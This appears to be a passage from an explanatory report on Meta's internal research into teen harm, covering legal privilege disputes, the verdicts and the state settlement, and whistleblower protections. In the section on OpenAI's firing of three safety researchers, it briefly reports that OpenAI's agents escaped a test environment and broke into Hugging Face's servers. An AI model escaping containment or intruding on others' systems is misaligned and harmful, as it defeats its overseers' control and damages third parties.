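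Press accounts of Zuckerberg's email differ on how drastic a change he had in mind. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* treats it as a proposal to do less safety research. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) describes him as asking whether Meta should stop studying harm to users' mental health. The sentences quoted from the email are milder. He also wrote that Meta deserved praise for this work and complained that leaks made it harder.

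At least two executives argued for continuing the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, called it "the responsible thing to do" but suggested limiting research to problems that showed a clear correlation with use of the company's products. That limit is awkward, because a company often needs research to discover whether a correlation exists. David Ginsberg, another vice president, wrote that internal research helped make a good product, apart from any social goals.

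A few days later Guy Rosen, who led the company's integrity work, set out a range of options with their pros and cons. They ran from centralising the teams that studied highly sensitive subjects, so that Meta could control who saw their work, to disbanding those teams and hiring outsiders when it needed a study. Executives recommended centralising. They planned to announce the change just after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress, but Mosseri objected that the news would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something". Meta announced it before he testified.

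Centralising the research let it continue but reduced the number of people who could read it. That makes leaks less likely, and it also makes an engineer working on a feed less likely to come across a finding about it.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told The Verge that the company was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and had used it to introduce accounts with built-in protections for teenagers. Meta continued to study sensitive subjects, such as teenagers' problematic use of Instagram and their exposure to "eating disorder adjacent" posts. But the public learnt about those two studies from a court and from Reuters, which is hard to reconcile with Stone's description of the research as transparent. Zuckerberg's email cannot explain every study that ended, since Meta had halted Project Mercury before he wrote it.

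### How lawyers enter the research

Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice out of court proceedings, but it does not protect the underlying facts. If a researcher asks a company lawyer whether a survey of teenagers would break privacy law, the question and the answer are privileged. Copying the lawyer into an email that reports the survey's results does not make those results privileged. A study that lawyers commission to prepare for a lawsuit has a stronger claim to protection, which gives a company a reason to route sensitive research through its lawyers from the start.

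Marking a document "privileged and confidential" is not enough to keep it private. Zuckerberg's email had those words in its subject line, and the public can now read it.

According to the Washington Post, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment, about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures. The newspaper relied on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. To reduce the risk of such research, staff were advised that they could involve lawyers, so that privilege would protect their communications, and describe findings more vaguely, avoiding words such as "illegal".

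Some legal advice on wording makes research more accurate. A narrower headline, for example, would have improved Instagram's 2019 slide on body image. In *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, which represent American businesses and online companies, argue that this kind of legal review is routine. Lawyers warn staff, for instance, not to present one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion or write "this is negligence" in their notes.

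It is different if the lawyer asks researchers to remove an accurate finding because a regulator might use it. One way to tell the two kinds of advice apart is to ask whether a careful scientist with no lawsuit to worry about would have made the same edit.

### The virtual-reality studies

On 9 September 2025, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former Meta researchers who had studied users of the company's virtual-reality products, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. They said Meta had suppressed or restricted research on dangers to children, and that its lawyers had helped control what researchers could study and record. Savage said Meta knew that many children below its minimum age were using the products and chose to ignore this.

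According to the Washington Post, a teenage boy interviewed in Germany told Sattizahn and a colleague that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn alleged that their boss ordered the recording and written notes of the boy's statement deleted.

Stone called the claims "nonsense" and said they relied on selectively leaked documents. He said Meta had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies connected to its virtual-reality division on subjects including young people's safety and well-being. On the deletion, the company said privacy rules require it to erase information collected from children under 13 without verified parental consent.

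The count of approved studies is evidence against the accusation that Meta stopped the research altogether. It doesn't refute the researchers' narrower claim, because a company can approve 180 studies and still alter them or refuse the most worrying questions. Privacy law might explain why Meta deleted a recording, but the company could probably have kept an anonymous note that a child under ten had received sexual propositions, which would have been enough to prompt further investigation.

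### The crime-fraud ruling

A dispute over four documents let courts see what Meta's lawyers had advised. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over the documents during the case, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. They contained messages its researchers exchanged between November 2022 and July 2023, when the company already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

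Privilege has a crime-fraud exception, which applies when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. In the District it also covers other misconduct that undermines the court process. Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents privately and applied the exception on 23 October 2025, in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. She described their contents:

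- In two documents, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
- In another, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- The last concerned legal advice on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

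Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had "sought and heeded" advice to obscure its potential liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she noted in a footnote that she was not asked to decide whether Meta had acted on the advice. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

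In January 2026 two California courts considered the same documents and refused to apply the exception. Berman (2026) explains the federal magistrate judge's reasoning in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*. Advice to destroy evidence would not be privileged, but in this case no evidence had been lost. Meta had already produced seven versions of the study discussed in two of the documents, and the passage that the lawyers had questioned was still in it. Staff changed the presentation slides, but the earlier versions survived. The judge ordered Meta to hand over the versions it had not yet produced, so that the plaintiffs could see the edits, and warned that the ruling depended on those versions existing.

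The other court, in Los Angeles, held that privilege covers legal advice about what direction future research should take, how to characterise the research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. A company's opponents can tell a jury that it did not publish a study, but they cannot see the legal advice behind that decision.

Williams refused to reconsider her decision, saying Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). In July the District's appeals court let her ruling stand because it found no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the decision does not fully endorse her reasoning. In May of that year, a federal judge ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck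 but kept messages about lawyers' changes to it privileged (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*).

The courts mostly agreed about what the messages contained, but they applied different tests. Williams looked at the apparent purpose of the advice, while the California judges looked for lost evidence. The California test protects studies that already exist, because a plaintiff can compare the draft with the final version. It does little when a lawyer persuades a company not to begin a study, because there is no draft to compare. Williams's test could cover that advice, but the business groups fear it would also expose ordinary advice on avoiding lawsuits, which companies would then stop seeking.

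In August 2026 the federal judge hearing the states' case against Meta criticised the company's use of privilege. Law360's *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns* reports that she told one of Meta's in-house lawyers that their understanding of the standard was wrong. She raised concerns about privilege again on the day she approved Meta's settlement with 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Later a federal judge in California ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for withheld documents. The order does not mean that all or most of the 300 claims were improper. A company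 can withhold privileged documents from an auditor as well as from plaintiffs.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Researchers at AI companies often work with outside evaluators, and disputes can arise over what the researchers may tell them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

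OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers after "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the specific violations.

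*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the three researchers' separate accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni said he believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

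In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had been developing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to people, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also said Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and that when she later opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

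The dispute concerned the handling of information, including Korbak's communication with an outside evaluator. It did not concern an engagement metric, and nobody has said that the three had found a harmful target. It is relevant to how freely employees can discuss what they find. The researchers said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers.

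Both sides' accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule on sensitive information while doing useful safety work. To judge whether the punishment was fair, an outsider would need to know the rules in force at the time, what OpenAI's investigation found, and how the company treated similar breaches by other staff. Even if OpenAI was right, employees who cannot tell which conduct led to the dismissals may avoid all contact with evaluators, including contact that the company would have allowed.

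### Does liability for knowing discourage research?

A company, like an executive who faces a personal penalty, has a reason to avoid research if it pays more for a harm it knew about than for one it didn't. An example with invented numbers shows how strong that reason can be. A company thinks there is a 40% chance that one of its features harms teenagers. A thorough study would cost $2 million and correctly determine whether it does. Repairing the feature would cost $40 million in lost revenue. If the company leaves a harmful feature in place, it will later pay $100 million in damages if it knew about the harm and $10 million if it didn't.

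| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Don't study, and keep the feature | 40% × $10 million | $4 million |
| Study, and repair the feature if it is harmful | $2 million + 40% × $40 million | $18 million |
| Study, and keep the feature even if it is harmful | $2 million + 40% × $100 million | $42 million |

A company that cares only about its own costs will not study the feature. If the feature's harm to teenagers is valued at $150 million, the decision not to study it leaves teenagers with an expected loss of $60 million, which the company could have prevented for $18 million.

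Direct evidence that companies behave this way is limited. Zuckerberg's email is the clearest sign that a chief executive considered the incentive, but he complained mainly about leaks and hostile press coverage, not damages. Changing liability rules would not remove those problems. His executives also rejected disbanding the teams. The General Motors example is only suggestive.

Research can also pay for itself, as Ginsberg pointed out. In the example, the company would choose to do the research if the results were worth more than $14 million to it in other ways, such as a better product or fewer users leaving. Google's research on annoying advertisements met that kind of test, but a study of a harm that never drives users away is less likely to meet it.

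One response is to hold companies liable for what they should have known. Suppose courts find half the time that a careful company would have discovered the harm, and then award the full $100 million. An ignorant company's average payment rises to $55 million, and the expected cost of not studying rises from $4 million to $22 million. Studying and repairing, at $18 million, is now cheaper. The company will switch to this option once it thinks the chance of such a ruling is above about 39%.

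The chance that a company is held liable for not studying harm depends on what courts expect of a careful company. If courts judge by usual industry practice, and few companies study the harm, each company can cite the others' inaction as a legal defence, much as Zuckerberg remarked that Apple studied none of this.

A duty to test avoids that problem because it applies to every company, so none gains an advantage by not looking for harm. In the example, a fine of more than $14 million for failing to study would be enough, whether or not the feature was harmful. But a company could comply with a weak study. Suppose it spends $500,000 on one with only a 10% chance of detecting a real harm, and is treated as unaware of the harm if the study misses it. Its expected cost is $5.7 million, far below the $18 million for a thorough study and a repair. A finding of no harm would also look reassuring.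 To be useful, the duty therefore has to specify the quality of the research, including how many people a company must survey and how small an effect the study must be able to detect.

The third proposal would protect companies that study and publish, by limiting the use of their findings against them in court. Full protection would remove the penalty for knowing about a harm but would not give the company a reason to repair it. If damages for a known harm fell to $10 million, the company could study the feature and keep it unchanged at an expected cost of $6 million, while repairing it would still bring the total to $18 million.

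Protection works better if a company has to publish and repair to qualify. A study can expose a company to claims for harm already done, even if the company repairs the feature at once. If those claims would cost another $20 million, studying and repairing has an expected cost of $26 million, compared with $22 million for staying ignorant under the "should have known" rule. Protecting the company from the extra claims lowers the expected cost of studying and repairing to $18 million. In this example, the company has a reason to study only if both rules apply.

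American law already has partial versions of this protection. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals report errors to outside safety organisations while keeping most of those reports out of lawsuits, but patients can still obtain their medical records. A law for platforms could similarly protect a company's analysis while leaving its logs and survey answers available to people who sue. Legal privilege works less well because a company loses it by publishing the lawyers' advice.

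Protecting internal research from use in lawsuits takes evidence away from people who may have been injured. Without Meta's internal studies, the states suing the company would have found it much harder to show what its executives had been told. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the additional research and repairs were worth that loss. A protected company could also still face leaks and headlines like those that prompted Zuckerberg's email.

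## How have courts treated what a company knew?

Plaintiffs have used Meta's internal research in several kinds of lawsuit, but its role varies because only some claims require proof that the company knew about the harm. Other claims can succeed even if the company never looked for it.

### What knowledge does in each kind of claim

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | How the company's knowledge matters |
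|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and this caused an injury | The plaintiff need only show that the company should have foreseen the harm, but an internal finding makes that easy |
| Failure to warn | The company did not tell users about a danger that it knew of or should have known of | A dated study can show when the company should have begun to warn people |
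| Consumer deception | A public statement or a serious omission was likely to mislead consumers | A private finding can show that the public statement was false |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with something the whole public shares, such as health | Carrying on after learning of the harm helps to show that the interference was intentional |
| Punitive damages | The company's conduct was bad enough to deserve punishment as well as an order to pay compensation | Usually essential |

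Judges sometimes describe negligence as a comparison between the cost of a precaution and the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repairing a feed would cost $40 million and would prevent $150 million of harm if the feed is harmful. If there is a 20% chance that it is harmful, the expected harm is $30 million, and a careful company might leave the feed alone. If a study then confirms the harm and the company still doesn't repair the feed, it saves $40 million while others suffer $150 million of harm.

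A deception claim can succeed on much weaker science, because the state does not have to prove that the product made anybody ill. If a company says its research found no sign of harm to girls, when many girls had reported harm in its own survey, the statement is misleading even if the survey was badly designed. Béjar's survey is therefore useful to the states, which can compare it with the prevalence figures that Meta published.

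Punitive damages have the most demanding standard of proof. In California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or manager with real authority over its policies took part in the conduct or approved it. A researcher's memo therefore isn't enough unless the plaintiff can connect it to someone at that level.

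### Getting past Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a girl sees a stranger's video praising starvation, she generally can't sue Instagram for showing it to her. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over the companies' own product designs and public statements.

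In 2021, a federal appeals court set an important precedent for the design argument when it let parents sue Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a filter that displayed the user's speed. Their sons had died in a high-speed car crash, and the parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. Their claim did not depend on anything another user had posted.

Feeds are a harder case, since an endless feed holds people's attention only if it contains posts they want to see. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects, and that this removes the core protection of Section 230 without repealing it.

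Courts have differed on which claims about product design can proceed. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, California, who oversees the national litigation, ruled on individuals' injury suits in November 2023. She held that Section 230 barred product-defect claims over endless feeds and the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, but she let claims over weak parental controls and age checks continue. In the Los Angeles state court, by contrast, the first plaintiff to go to trial built her case around infinite scroll and autoplay.

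Meta asked the federal appeals court for the western states to rule early that Section 230 barred the claims against it. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs on this point, reports in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the court held it had no jurisdiction at that stage.

The First Amendment's protection of speech raises a similar problem. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. But the court did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to what users do. A feed ranked by predicted comments may or may not be one of these, because companies also build rules about quality and safety into the ranking.

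Suing over a company's own statements avoids most of these difficulties. Section 230 covers information that somebody else provided, so it doesn't protect a blog post by Meta's own staff, and the First Amendment gives little protection to a business's misleading claims about its product. A company can still argue that the statement was true, was an opinion, or was part of a public debate rather than its marketing.

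### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of these injury cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman whom the court called Kaley, or KGM. She blamed the companies for an addiction that began in her childhood and, she said, made her mental health problems worse. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) dates the verdict to 25 March 2026.

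After a five-week trial, the jury found that Meta and Google had both been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million.

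Meta responded publicly that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." That may be true and still not be a complete defence, because a substantial factor need not be the only or main cause. Jurors could accept that Kaley had other troubles and still hold the companies responsible for making them worse.

The punitive award is the part of the verdict most directly related to what the companies knew. Under California's rule, the jurors must have believed that someone with real authority at each company had acted with conscious disregard for users' safety, or with some other form of malice, oppression or fraud. Because jurors don't give reasons, outsiders cannot tell which internal documents persuaded them or exactly what they thought the executives had known.

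On 9 June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. She also refused a new trial. Letting the verdict stand required her to find that the evidence could support it, but not to agree with it. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too. The appeals will probably involve Section 230, since the defendants repeatedly objected at trial that questions were straying into the content of posts.

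The case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. If 3,000 other plaintiffs each won $4.2 million from Meta, the company would owe them $12.6 billion. This figure only illustrates the scale, since the plaintiffs' injuries and histories differ and many might lose.

### New Mexico's two decisions

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ruled against Meta in a case the state brought under its consumer protection law, and set a penalty of $375 million. The law allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. Meta argued that it removes the great majority of bad content, but this did not address the accusation that it had misled people about what remained.

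A judge then decided the state's public nuisance claim without a jury. In August the First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to abate harm to young people. Abatement money pays for reducing an ongoing harm, for example through treatment or prevention, rather than for punishing the defendant or compensating particular victims.

In written findings, the judge cited Meta's internal research on problematic use and held that the company's published reports had not adequately disclosed the risks. These findings make the decision better evidence of what Meta knew than either jury's verdict. Meta is challenging both New Mexico judgments, which total $942 million.

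In October, another New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech, and a judge ordered the company to pay a far larger penalty, $25 billion. Meta said it would appeal, according to *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Consumer penalties can be this large because they may depend on how many times a company misled people, whereas an injury award depends on how badly one person was hurt.

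### The states' trial in Oakland

Thirty-three states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, and 29 of them took the case to trial, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*. They made three kinds of claim:

- Meta had made deceptive statements about the risks of its platforms.
- It had used features that induce compulsive use in minors, which the states called an unfair trade practice.
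- It had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

Knowledge is part of the third claim because the Act covers services aimed at children, and other services only if they actually know that a user is under 13. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found that Meta had not met the Act's notice and consent requirements, if the Act applied. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that she left the question of what Meta knew about users under 13 for trial, along with the disputes over deception and harmful design.

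The trial opened on 18 August with the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. California's lawyer told the jury that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm. The states relied heavily on internal research and messages that Meta had been forced to hand over, and Béjar testified in the first week. The Wisconsin Department of Justice said the allegation was that Meta designed Instagram to addict children, documented the resulting harm and failed to warn parents. Meta replied that it had always acted reasonably and lawfully.

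Estimates of how much the four states wanted from Meta differ widely. *Four states want Meta to pay $1.4 trillion in youth addiction case* (Miller, July 2026) gives the figure in its title, while *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) puts it at roughly $200 billion.

No jury decided between them, because on 26 August, in the trial's second week, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Gonzalez Rogers entered the agreement as a consent judgment the same day. Meta admitted nothing, and she did not have to decide whether the allegations were true. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) cites the usual test, whether an agreement is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy, and adds that the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years.

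The settlement also led the court to cancel a September deadline for filing exhibits. Rossini (2026) points out in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that outsiders will now see only part of the evidence about Meta's research and its lawyers' handling of it.

### What Meta agreed to pay

The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years. About $12 billion of that is guaranteed, and Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments. California, for example, will receive about $154 million a year, or $1.5 billion in all, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. California's maximum is $2.2 billion. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, which is why some reports give a total of $18 billion.

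The sum is a poor measure of how much Meta paid over harm to teenagers, because the agreement also resolves other claims. For example, Wisconsin's statement mentions a payment over Meta's sharing of nonpublic information.

The contingent part gives the states a reason to press Meta's rivals, each of which would have to pay about $5.3 billion. It also protects Meta, which would be less likely to lose teenagers to those rivals if they all followed the same rules. If the rivals join, Meta's daily limit and night-time block will become stricter and last ten years instead of five.

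### What Meta agreed to change

Meta's staff had already proposed or tested several of the changes that the company accepted for users under 18.

| Term of the settlement | Earlier work at Meta |
|---|---|
| Like counts hidden by default | Instagram tested this in 2019 as Project Daisy, and researchers tentatively recommended launching it |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | A vice president sought a permanent ban in 2019, which the states say Zuckerberg rejected in 2020 |
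| A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling | Instagram's "Take a Break" made a similar suggestion, which the states say users mostly dismissed |
| The option of a feed that is not personalised | Meta and outside academics tested chronological feeds on adults in 2020 |

These overlaps show that the changes were feasible years earlier, but not that they work. Tests of hidden like counts and chronological feeds had mixed results.

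The time limits may matter more. Teenagers will have two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can lift the limit. Teenagers could bypass TikTok's limit with a passcode, so this one should have more effect on heavy users. But two hours is more than the 108.5 minutes a day that teenagers averaged on TikTok before its limit, so a typical teenager might never reach it. The default settings also block access between midnight and 6 a.m. and mute most notifications during school hours.

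Default time limits and night-time blocks are also among the features that Gonzalez Rogers ruled out in 2023 as grounds for a product-defect claim. A company can agree to changes that a court might not have ordered. Calvert notes the criticism that some of the terms would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. If so, the states obtained rules through the settlement that they could not have legislated.

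Other critics think the terms do too little. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote Jennifer King of Stanford University, who says that infinite scroll remains. EPIC objects that teenagers will get the ordinary ranked feed unless they or their parents choose otherwise, and that Meta can still use their behaviour to work out what keeps them on the app. The Center for Digital Democracy, in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), makes the same complaint about advertising, which depends on holding attention.

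Judging by Meta's own research, this is a serious gap. Many teenagers will stay with the ranked feed, and offering them a second feed is not the same as making the changes to recommendations that Instagram's researchers suggested in 2021.

### The cases that continued

Florida refused to join the settlement. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the sum "weak" and said the state would not be bought off for "pennies on the dollar", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*. By early October he had asked a state court to make Meta check users' ages and curb addictive features. He argues that the settlement shows Meta can do this, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a settlement to prove that the defendant was liable, but Florida is using this one to show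 that the changes are practical.

The agreement does not affect claims by individuals or school districts. It gives them no right to sue if Meta breaks its terms, and it sets no standard of care outside the places that joined. Even so, the companies have repeatedly settled test cases. All of them settled with the first school district chosen for trial. In July, a Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

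A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with the claims of two girls, aged 16 and 18. They said they started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at about nine. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both. Meta settled with one before jury selection and the other two days after it began, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on 2 November that Snap had settled too. As a result, no second jury has tested the first jury's reasoning.

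Within hours of its agreement with the states, Meta published an open letter asking TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections. Calvert wrote in September that the two companies might not accept the offer. Paying would spare them a suit by the states, but they may object to the price or to redesigning their products. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, said the states remained engaged with other social media companies and would "not stand down".

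### What the outcomes prove

The Los Angeles jury made findings about one woman and two companies. Those findings don't bind the next jury, which would hear a different person's case, and an appeals court may set them aside. New Mexico's judgments cover the whole state, but they are being challenged too.

The Oakland settlement contains no findings, and it is weak evidence that Meta expected to lose. If Meta faced a possible penalty of $200 billion, paying $12 billion would be worthwhile on average as long as it put the chance of that penalty above 6%. The states also had reasons to accept less than they had asked for, since Meta might have won at trial or on appeal, and continuing the case would have delayed the product changes.

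Many people have called the settlement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment. The District of Columbia's attorney general described it as the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, according to Congress Heights on the Rise's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026). In 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. In that case too, attorneys general used internal documents to argue that an industry had publicly denied what its own scientists knew, and the companies accepted limits on how they could sell to young people.

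Causation is much weaker here. Smokers are roughly 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, and a standard calculation turns such a ratio into the share of cases among exposed people that the exposure caused:

share caused = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

For smokers with lung cancer, the share of cases caused by smoking is between 93% and 97%. The largest Facebook deactivation study implies a much smaller share. If leaving the service would reduce the proportion of users in serious difficulty from 5% to 4.4%, as in the earlier illustration, the relative risk is about 1.14 and the service causes about 12% of the cases among its users. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that her explanation is more likely than not, so this average would not be enough by itself.

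Kaley could win despite such figures because the jury heard evidence about her, not about an average adult who left Facebook for five extra weeks. A person who used several apps heavily throughout childhood may have suffered far more than average. But her lawyers could not show how she would have grown up without the apps, and researchers still disagree about the effects on teenagers in general. Techdirt argues that the verdicts rest on a scientific premise that experts reject.

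The comparison with tobacco is therefore stronger for the deception claims than for the injury claims. A state that sues over a misleading statement needs to show what the company had found and what it told the public, and Meta's documents are good evidence of both. They are much weaker evidence that Instagram caused a particular girl's depression.

### How large are the sums?

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, or $550 million a day.

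| Payment | Amount | Time Meta took to earn it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, Meta's share | $4.2 million | 11 minutes |
| New Mexico jury's penalty over harm to children | $375 million | 16 hours |
| New Mexico abatement order | $567 million | 25 hours |
| States' settlement, guaranteed part | About $12 billion | 22 days |
| States' settlement, maximum | $17.1 billion | 31 days |
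| New Mexico penalty over privacy and hate speech | $25 billion | 45 days |

Rossini calculates that the full settlement is roughly 1% of what Meta can expect to earn over the same ten years. Meta told investors that its financial guidance would not change, apart from an expense in a single quarter.

A company deciding whether to keep a profitable target would compare these payments with what the target earns. The guaranteed part of the settlement averages $1.2 billion a year, while 1% of Meta's revenue is about $2 billion a year. If a harmful target raised revenue by 1% at little extra cost, keeping it would be profitable even if the company expected to sign a similar settlement every decade. The product changes could affect the decision more than the payments do, because a teenager locked out of the app at midnight sees no advertisements until morning.

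## How could the findings reach people outside the company?

Most of the findings about Meta became public because Haugen copied documents or because governments sued and obtained internal research through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Both routes are slow. Instagram's 2019 slide on body image took about two years to reach the public, and the results of the Project Mercury pilot took five.

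Lawmakers have created or proposed faster routes, but many of them cover illegal conduct or catastrophes. A finding that a metric makes users somewhat unhappier may involve neither.

### Whistleblowers

Haugen took her complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rules on what companies tell investors. Federal law protects people who report possible breaches of securities law to the SEC. If the penalties exceed $1 million, they can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Haugen's lawyers therefore had to argue that Facebook had misled investors about its findings on users. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) quotes the Washington Post, which wrote that the documents gave "ample evidence" that Facebook's researchers had found ways to reduce polarisation and incitement, and that executives had often declined to use them.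 Declining to use such methods is not a securities offence, although misleading investors about it may be.

The SEC handles complaints confidentially, so the public learnt about the documents from the press and Congress. Going to the press is riskier for an employee than complaining to the SEC. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two former Boeing employees, holding that the main whistleblower law for staff of listed companies does not protect leaks to journalists.

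| Law | Status | What the employee must be reporting | Does it cover a finding that a metric lowers well-being? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal securities laws | In force | A possible breach of securities law | Only if the company misled investors |
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | A suspected breach of any law | Only if the company also broke a law, for example by deceiving consumers |
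| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A danger from a catastrophic AI risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | Almost never |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | A security lapse, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Possibly, if the harm is severe |

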